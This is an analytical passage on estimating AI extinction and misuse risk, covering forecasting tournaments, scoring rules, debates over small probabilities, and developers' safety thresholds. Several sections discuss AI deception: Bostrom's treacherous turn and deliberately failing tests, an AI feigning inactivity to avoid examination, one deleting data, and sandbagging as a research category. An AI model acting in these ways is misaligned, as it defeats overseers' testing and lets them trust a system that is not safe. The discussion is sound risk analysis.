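The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, was the most careful attempt to collect such judgements that Narayanan and Kapoor knew of. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. These were the estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

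| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people mostly kept their initial beliefs because there was little evidence that could have changed them.

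The institute also surveyed the public, and the results show how much a question's wording can matter. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. People rarely use percentages for very small chances, so asking for a percentage may push answers up, while the lightning example may push them down. Specialists may well be less sensitive to wording than the public. But at least one of the two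 medians is wrong by a factor of several hundred, and the survey doesn't show which.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set these aside because people use high estimates to justify restricting AI. That is a fair way to decide who has to justify a restriction, but it does not show that the true probability is low.

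### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction, a good record on elections is little reason to trust one over another. They say such a record would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that a record is almost useless for showing whether someone exaggerates rare dangers.

In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, G says 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster by construction. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F would score higher?

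The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under either rule, G falls behind F on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average lead is about 0.000025 points per forecast, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. Over *n* forecasts, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to about 0.3/√*n*, so it takes more than a hundred million forecasts to make that effect as small as F's lead. Under the Brier score, the lead is smaller and it takes about a trillion forecasts. If G never goes below ε, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier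 score.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from experience, because the huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events, most of them fairly ordinary. If they both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, around a thousand events would be enough. About five would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. The difficulty is finding a thousand events that resemble extinction from AI, which is the problem of the missing reference class again.

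They also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes the opposite mistake without limit, so a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. They think this encourages an unsure forecaster to choose a figure near the top of their range. But suppose you think the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. The best figure to report is the average, just over 1%, which looks high only compared with the lower guess. It is also the right figure to use if you have to bet on the event.

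### Reasons a government can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, since others can ignore the odds. But a government that stops companies from publishing their models' weights imposes a loss on those companies and on everyone who would have used the models. They can fairly ask why, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance is a weak reason if the forecaster cannot explain the figure.

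Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate many existing laws and prevent most new ones. Reasonable people dispute the evidence behind many ordinary regulations. The objection is less damaging to a more modest version of the principle, which requires governments to justify a policy more fully the more it costs and the more unevenly those costs fall. Narayanan and Kapoor say explanation matters most in such cases. On this version, a government would need much stronger reasons to halt AI development than to require developers to take reasonable care.

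They returned to the principle in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the California AI safety bill that Tokson supported as an example. They say that some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but that in their own experience many scholars opposed the bill because they found the government's reasons unconvincing and thought it was exceeding its authority. This shows that weak reasons can cost a law political support, but not that the reasons for this bill were weak.

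### What this leaves for a developer

The 2024 essay is only about public policy. It does not object to forecasting as an academic activity and says that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". So the demand for public justification does not stop a developer from adding safeguards to its own model. Anthropic was spending its own money when it put filters on Claude Opus 4, and a biologist who found them annoying could use another company's model.

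The doubts about the numbers remain, since a company's guess is no more accurate than anyone else's. But a company need not convince everybody else before acting on its guess, just as the homeowner may insure her house against meteorites even if her neighbours think she is wasting her money.

But if a released model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never agreed to the risk, so releasing it isn't an entirely private decision. If people who bear the burden of a decision are entitled to reasons they could accept, the potential victims seem to be entitled to them too, and a developer that leaves the filters off would have to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their principle to the state's use of power and need not accept this extension. But anyone who does accept it can't treat releasing a model without filters as a default that needs no defence.

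Their doubts about evidence apply less to a weapon than to extinction, because some relevant records exist. titotal describes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a probability of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. He advises against taking this figure seriously, since a slight bend in the trend would make it at least a thousand times smaller. But an attack that kills about a thousand people is within the range of the data, so it requires no such extrapolation. The records don't show how much a new model would add to the danger, but together with experiments like the trial by Hong and colleagues, they give a developer more evidence than anybody has for extinction.

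### When good behaviour never counts as evidence

The legal scholar John Danaher's paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) examines an argument that seems to imply that testing a model cannot remove a developer's doubts.

The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose engineers test an advanced AI repeatedly in a closed environment, and it always behaves well. Bostrom warns that a hostile AI, if clever enough, would also behave well to get people to release it, then turn against them once they could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such an AI might even fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable.

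Danaher compares this reasoning to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Many atheists treat suffering that seems to serve no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little of God's possible reasons to conclude that suffering that seems pointless really is. Bostrom similarly denies that we can conclude that an AI is safe from how safe it seems. Both arguments depend on a mind far superior to ours whose plans we may not understand.

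Critics of sceptical theism complain that it would leave people unable to make ordinary moral decisions. If you found a badly injured child tied to a tree, you would help, but if you believed that any suffering might be necessary for some hidden good, you would not know whether you should. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may cause a similar problem. If good behaviour is never evidence of safety, then an existing AI could be hiding its abilities, and he gave Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, as examples. People have learned which machines to trust by watching how they behave, and he compares abandoning that method to David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow.

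He draws two incompatible conclusions without choosing between them. The result may be absurd, in which case we should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and keep testing carefully. Or Bostrom may be right about how a superior mind could deceive us, in which case we should be far more worried than Bostrom is and shut down AI research altogether.

Developers can avoid this dilemma if their tests would sometimes catch a hostile AI's deception. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its system is hostile, and a safe system always passes. If a hostile system would also always pass, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs. But if a hostile system would have only a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, five passes reduce the probability to about 0.35%.

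In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and can use other AI systems to help. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, which shows that testers can catch some of it. These observations don't show how much testers have missed, and a much more capable system might be much harder to catch.

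The example argument has a similar weakness. Its third premise is that the developer cannot rule out that its model helps novices. If no test could rule this out, the premise is true of every model and gives the developer no reason to protect one model more than another.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Tokson thinks his precedents for each step towards extinction show that the experts are not just guessing. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, meant to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead, and another pretended to be inactive so that researchers would not examine it. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. He admits that none of these precedents is the same as an AI causing human extinction, but says that evidence for any new kind of event has this limitation.

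These examples make the scenario harder to dismiss as fantasy, but they help much less in estimating its probability. One reader of the 2024 essay attempted an estimate in the comments at AI as Normal Technology by multiplying the probabilities of each step. The reader gave a 95% chance that somebody builds AI with general human abilities, a 65% chance that powerful, goal-directed systems arrive before anyone has an easy way to control them, a 20% chance that control fails, a 50% chance that the uncontrolled AI is able to take over, and a 15% chance that no friendly AI stops it. The product is about 1%. If the last three figures could each be off by a factor of two, the answer could be anything from 0.1% to 7%. The reader's own estimate was nearer one in 10,000, and they adjusted the 1% downwards because predictions of doom have a poor record.

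Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also go wrong if the steps are connected. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage may be more likely to survive the next. Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should expect disaster to be more likely than it first seems, because of how the layers are related.

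Professional forecasters often give a different defence, that even a rough number is more informative than a word. Two people who call a disaster "extremely unlikely" may go years without noticing that one means 2% and the other means one in a million. Numbers also show when opinion is changing. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. News articles in the same period contradicted one another.

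This is a good reason to write forecasts down, but wars have precedents, and everyone could check within weeks whether the forecasters had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such events. They also doubt that numbers prevent misunderstanding. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, Lina Khan bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

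Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The most damaging objection to this conclusion is that if nobody knows whether the risk is 10% or one in a million, we can't be sure it is small enough to ignore. A reader at AI as Normal Technology accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

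Opponents of precaution can defend part of their position by appealing to the burden of proof. If people should be free to build things unless the state has a good reason to stop them, then ignorance about the risk is a reason to leave developers alone, and nobody has to show that the risk is low. But this defence relies on a view about liberty, and someone who thinks developers should have to prove their products safe could start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion. The defence also doesn't support the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely, which is a prediction about an unprecedented situation and needs its own evidence.

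### What they recommend instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, but through policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. To reduce the uncertainty, they want governments to pay for research into how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, and to require companies to report accidents. They also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm. They list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government as measures that would be useful whatever happens with AI.

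"AI as Normal Technology" rejects what it calls nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few organisations, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. The paper argues that such restrictions could increase the danger, mainly because one flaw can affect everybody at once if most of the economy relies on a few models, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the added danger is greater than the danger the restrictions would remove.

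For biological weapons, they favour defences further along the path to an attack. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. But if AI multiplies the number of capable attackers by ten, a screening system that stops 99 attempts in 100 will let ten times as many through.

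Filters on a model do slightly worse by that test, because they have a small downside even if the model is harmless. A developer could reasonably accept this, but would first have to decide that the danger was likely enough to justify even a small loss, so robust policies reduce the need for probabilities without removing it. A government choosing how much to spend on screening has to make a similar judgement.

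In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to precaution than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. They write that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification, because it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm. The justification must be stronger still if a measure restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if a government imposes it by emergency powers rather than the normal democratic process. Much of this does not apply to a developer that adds filters voluntarily, because it is not using state power.

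Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting the best models gains only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. If so, one company's filters protect the public only until an unfiltered model becomes as capable. Those months could still be useful if governments spent them strengthening other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little so far, and that the American government is bad at the kind of coordination their plan requires. A developer deciding on a release this year has to base the decision on the defences that exist now, which are weaker than the ones they recommend.

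Their advice also depends on AI continuing to develop roughly as earlier technologies did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that this way of thinking about AI is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. Policymakers would need warning of such a break. Here the 2024 essay does find a use for forecasting in public policy, because forecasters can predict how AI will perform on particular tasks, and everyone can soon see whether they were right.

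## The case for acting on a rough probability

A developer can decline to say how likely a catastrophe is, but it still has to decide whether to release its model and whether to add filters. If it releases the model without filters, it acts as if the danger is too small to justify a modest expense. If it abandons the model, it acts as if the danger is large. People who favour precaution in proportion to a rough probability argue that the developer might as well state its estimate, so that it and others can check whether the precautions match it.

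Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people and filters would prevent half of such attacks. If the developer puts the chance of an attack at 10%, the filters save 500 lives on average, and the developer should probably also consider much stronger measures. At 1 in 1,000, they save five lives on average, which may still justify a modest cost. At one in a million, they save 0.005, and the developer might reasonably spend the money on something else.

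The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2024) argues in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* that rough estimates are better than none, and that people who refuse to quantify something often end up counting it as zero. He was writing about charity, but a company could easily make the same mistake. If its release plan includes computing costs and lost customers but leaves out a harm that nobody could quantify, the harm will not affect the decision.

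Refusing to quantify doesn't always have this result. A developer that follows maximin also gives no number, yet it treats the danger as if it were certain. A developer that does estimate the probability doesn't need an exact figure. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think the sensible estimate of the chance that the next object will be toothpaste is a range, perhaps 10% to 80%, which is known as an imprecise probability. Elga disagrees, but a range is often enough for a decision. If a developer thinks the chance of an attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and filters would be worthwhile even at 1 in 10,000, it can add them without narrowing the range.

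### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander named the common mistake of saying that a situation is completely uncertain and then concluding that it will be fine.

Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Cowen thought the same was true of AI. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

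Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and that wouldn't reassure anyone. He then tries three ways to rescue Cowen's argument.

The argument that AI won't kill all of humanity because things very rarely do depends on what we compare AI with. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped us out, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species descended from an earlier human ancestor and replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100%. He doesn't endorse the second figure, but uses it to make the same point about reference classes as Narayanan and Kapoor.

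Another way to estimate the risk is to count the possible outcomes. If the starship's visit could end in a hundred ways and only one of them kills us, the risk might seem to be 1%. But anyone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred harmless endings. The number of endings people can imagine has nothing to do with how likely each one is.

The last is to assume that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander says that some doctors reasoned this way early in the coronavirus pandemic. Although nobody had shown that the virus didn't spread between people, they found no study showing that it did, told the public there was no evidence of it, and resisted precautions.

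Cowen could reply that he was recommending a policy, not predicting a good outcome. A society that stopped whenever it couldn't foresee the consequences would never have adopted printing, or perhaps even fire. This is a respectable argument, but it assumes the chance of disaster is small enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Calling that chance "distant" is already an estimate, and Alexander complains that the word could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

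The opposite mistake is to go from "we cannot know" to "it is likely". Alexander comes close to encouraging this when he says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, as with "are bloxors greeblic?", where we don't even know what the words mean. The rule fails once we know a little more. If it gave 50% to extinction from AI this century, it would also give 50% to AI making everyone rich and 50% to AI changing very little. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150%. Alexander does not use the rule for AI. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%, and he thinks anyone with a different figure should make a specific case for it.

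### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues for precaution from four premises, trying to assume as little as possible about AI.

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, sooner or later. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
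2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive this for long.
3. Even if progress is gradual, people could plausibly lose control of their future little by little.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or loss of control. They call for urgent research and precautions.

He concludes that the risk from AI calls for urgent research and precautions. He leaves open what the precautions should be, because he is answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

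Premise 4 is a precautionary principle, and its knowledge condition is that the risk be "credible". Chappell at least gives an example of a credible risk: a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving.

A 1% chance that superintelligence arrives is a much weaker claim than a 1% chance of extinction. If superintelligence would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is 1 in 1,000, and if that chance is 1%, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000. Chappell doesn't choose between such figures, so his argument doesn't determine how much anyone should spend.

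A reader who posts as fergusq rejected the 1% figure, arguing that a randomly chosen decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence and that present language models are not a step towards it. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely now than in a randomly chosen decade, because AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence may arrive soon.

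The reader then brought up Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell answered that Lovelace's contemporaries could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have allowed some chance that it wouldn't. He then imagined a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and said he would find it incredible if the present were not on it.

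This does give a reason for a figure near 1%. If superintelligence grows out of one of 100 such periods and we can't tell which, each has a 1% chance. But fergusq could agree that the present is one of those periods and still deny that it has an equal chance, because current methods might be a dead end. Another reader, David Mathers, replied that being nearly certain of a dead end takes great confidence when well-informed people disagree. He discussed a 25% chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, which averages 2.5% a decade. Someone who thought the next decade only a fifth as likely as the average one to produce it would still give it 0.5%.

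Rough probabilities like these can't be checked soon. One reader, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance in the next decade and someone who gives it 1 in 50,000 could both watch the decade pass uneventfully and feel vindicated. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which of them is right, but it affects both estimates equally.

### Why one credible model can be enough

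Chappell makes a more general point in an earlier essay, "Rule High Stakes In, Not Out". People often pick the theory they think most likely and decide what to do as if it were true. Chappell thinks this is a mistake when a less likely theory implies much higher stakes. The essay became the subject of a dispute between Chappell and the philosopher David Thorstad.

Suppose you are 99% confident in a model that predicts a precaution will save 100 lives, and 1% confident in another that predicts it will save a million. The expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,099, and the unlikely model accounts for 99% of that total. Even if you dropped your confidence in it to 1 in 10,000, it would still account for about half. So a critic has to show that the second model is extremely improbable, not just that it is probably false.

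Chappell adds an exception for cases where an equally credible model implies the opposite. If you also gave a 1% chance to a model on which the same precaution causes a million deaths, the expected gain and loss would cancel out. A reader who posts as TFD thinks this exception covers more cases than it seems to. Many moderate losses could together outweigh one huge gain, so we can't be sure of the total until we have considered the other possibilities too. This matters little for a filter with few side effects, but a great deal for a halt to AI development, which could cause many deaths if it delayed new medicines.

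### The nontrivial probability gambit

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects to how people arrive at the 1%. His main targets are arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our highest priorities. He complains that when he questions a claim these arguments rely on, defenders often offer no new evidence. They reply that the claim must have at least some modest probability, and that this is enough.

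The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. It matters because surviving a disaster is worth less if the danger never ends. With a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity would last about five centuries on average, so escaping one disaster would gain only a little time. If the risk fell by a factor of 100,000 and stayed there, the average would be about 50 million years.

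Thorstad first points out that people can invent rival scenarios without end. Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth having. Critics answered that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and another in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living things. The sensible response is to say that there is no reason to believe in Carol, rather than to invent a kind dictator who cancels her out.

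Thorstad also argues that most strong claims about the future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%. If only one of a million detailed stories about the next billion years can be true, their average probability cannot exceed one in a million. Thorstad says he would give the carols less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A claim about the far future therefore needs evidence to reach 1%, and he thinks the time of perils hypothesis, in the form longtermists need, does not yet have enough. That form requires risk to be perhaps 10–20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million or a billion years.

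Thorstad's last point is that small probabilities compound when an argument depends on several of them. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and its defender gives each a 1% chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. An argument might still work if its defender does this once, but Thorstad doubts that it would after a dozen times. He has seen the move used to defend large estimates of future population, and again three days later to defend giving any weight to tiny probabilities.

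The calculation changes if the claims support one another. If the first claim has a 1% chance of being true, and each of the other four has a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 1,600. The calculation also changes if the claims are alternatives. Five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 1% chance, give a total chance of about 4.9%. We therefore have to know whether the conclusion depends on all of the claims or only one of them before we multiply their probabilities.

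### Whose starting point needs defending

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and had not claimed to show that the time of perils hypothesis deserves that probability. He was objecting to an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that it was unlikely to support longtermism, even though a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 10% chance of being true.

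Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand uncertainty. He had called the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers could choose their own probabilities, and he said that most of them find longtermist claims even less plausible than he does. That may be so, but Chappell was right that a reader who saw only the words "probably false" could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Thorstad and Chappell disagree more deeply about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks a strong, implausible claim has a tiny probability until someone produces evidence for it. Chappell objects that people disagree about which claims are implausible. He reads Thorstad as assuming that humans could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and says he can't imagine being so confident about technology even a few centuries from now. He says that insisting others accept your starting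 point unless they can argue you out of it is "just stacking the deck".

He also notes that "implausible" has a weaker meaning. It is implausible that your house will burn down this year, in the sense that you don't expect it to, but the chance is high enough to justify insurance.

Mathers thinks Thorstad could be right that the time of perils is very improbable, but gives several reasons to treat it differently from the time of carols. The carols are a much more specific prediction. People also want to survive and will probably keep trying to, so they might bring about a lasting fall in the risk on purpose, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. These reasons show that the time of perils is more likely than the carols, but not that its probability is anywhere near 1%, since it could be a trillion times as likely as the carols and still be negligible.

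A probability close to zero therefore needs as much defence as a probability of 1%. Thorstad's point about mutually exclusive stories helps somewhat to justify a near-zero probability for a very detailed prediction. It helps less with a broad prediction such as "Something will go badly wrong with AI this century", which covers a huge number of stories whose probabilities add up.

### Pascal's mugging and probability cutoffs

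Even a tiny probability can dominate a calculation if the stakes are large enough. One blogger whom Thorstad quotes gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people, which makes the expected number 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by only 1 in 10²⁰ would then save an expected 10²⁸ lives. Dividing by another 10¹⁰ to account for five doubtful claims would still leave 10¹⁸, far more than the number of people now alive.

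The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a term that *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people in another universe. You think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth, so the expected number of deaths from refusing is one hundred-millionth. He then raises the number of victims to 10³⁰. If your probability stays the same, the expected number of deaths rises to 10 billion, and by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet, though almost nobody thinks you should.

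One response is that the probability should fall as the threat grows, because anyone can make up a larger number. Another is to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces this idea back to the eighteenth-century French thinkers D'Alembert and Buffon. Thorstad lists three proposed cutoffs, which differ enormously:

| Proposed by | Cutoff | About as likely as |
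|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 1 in 100,000 | 17 heads in a row |
| Borel | 1 in a million | 20 heads in a row |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | 51 heads in a row |

Thorstad also quotes a defence of longtermism by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They point out that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, or a seat belt to drive 500 miles, although the risk of dying is only about one in a million. They think it plausible that spending $1 billion carefully would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. This is ten times Borel's cutoff and equal to Condorcet's. Thorstad replies that the chance becomes much smaller once it also depends on doubtful claims about the far future and about ethics. Five independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, would reduce it to 1 in 10¹⁵, still just above Monton's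 cutoff, and a sixth would put it well below that cutoff.

A series of trades shows an awkward consequence of cutoffs. You can save 1,000 people for certain, but are offered a 99% chance of saving a million instead. The next trade multiplies your chance by 99% again and raises the number saved to a billion, and the offers continue in the same way. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 1,400 of them you have less than one chance in a million of saving anybody. To avoid ending up there, you have to reject one of the trades, although it looks just like the one before, or give up the idea that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

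Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks it better to accept that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can outweigh a guaranteed benefit. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the more plausible moderate views avoid some of the objections to moderation, and that the other objections are problems for both sides. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between them. He argues that a rational person may give such small chances a lot of weight or rather little, as long as they avoid the most sweeping version of either attitude.

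### Far-future claims and a developer's decision

The dispute over cutoffs hardly affects a developer deciding whether to add filters against biological weapons. If the developer puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, its estimate is a hundred times Condorcet's cutoff, the highest of the three. The victims would be people who are alive now or soon will be, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how many people will live in a million years or argue that the world will become permanently safer. An attack on 10,000 people also doesn't outweigh every other consideration, as 10⁵² future lives would.

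The developer still has to multiply the probabilities of the steps between its model and an attack, but it can test some of those steps, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work, and lower its estimate if the results are reassuring. By contrast, nobody can run a trial to find out whether the risk of extinction will fall in the year 2500.

Superintelligence is a harder case. Chappell's premises concern only the next decade. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, the expected loss among the roughly 8 billion people alive today is 800,000 lives. But Thorstad, besides doubting claims about distant centuries, also questions whether AI poses a significant near-term risk of extinction and whether anyone knows how to reduce it. Chappell's argument needs fewer doubtful claims than one about the next million years, so there are fewer probabilities to multiply, but each claim still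 needs evidence.

Economic models can justify drastic precautions even when they give little weight to the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year, so a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of its full value. The model assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Even so, if the whole danger came at the moment when AI took over, the planner would develop the technology only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%. The superforecasters' median estimate was higher, at 0.38%, although it covered the whole period up to 2100. If nobody could stop the development of AI, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a risk of about 1%.

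These results show that someone can take a small risk of extinction very seriously without caring much about the distant future. The model assumes the 1% risk rather than estimating it. The 10% is also the price of removing the danger completely, which no available safety measure does. A government that spent the money on research of doubtful value might get very little for it.

A rough probability is most useful to a developer when the same choice is right across most of the plausible range. If a biological attack would kill 10,000 people, and informed people put the chance of one anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, then filters that prevent half of such attacks would save between 50 lives and 0.05 lives on average. Cheap filters look worthwhile over much of that range. A year's delay would also keep a useful model from legitimate users, so it might be worthwhile only near the top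 of the range. To justify a delay, the developer would need better evidence about where the true figure lies.

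## What AI developers do when they cannot rule a danger out

Under their own safety policies, the largest AI developers have to test what a model can do and protect it accordingly. They do not need even a rough estimate of how likely an attack is.

A developer first defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model and adds the safeguards if the model reaches the threshold or if the tests don't settle whether it has. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach its thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them".

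OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. The thresholds that matter for the cases below are these:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must have in place |
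|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Give significant help to people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Defences against misuse, and security against theft of the model's weights |
| OpenAI High, biology | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Safeguards before release |
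| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a model with a world that has no such models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's biology threshold, which measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's safeguards target help beyond what people could do without language models. So a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help.

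OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet a list of criteria, including that the company can measure them. It keeps some other dangers, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests, in a research category while it develops tests for them. The rule can therefore still be applied when the probability of an attack is unknown, but it offers much less protection against an ability that nobody knows how to test.

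### How the rule moves the burden of proof

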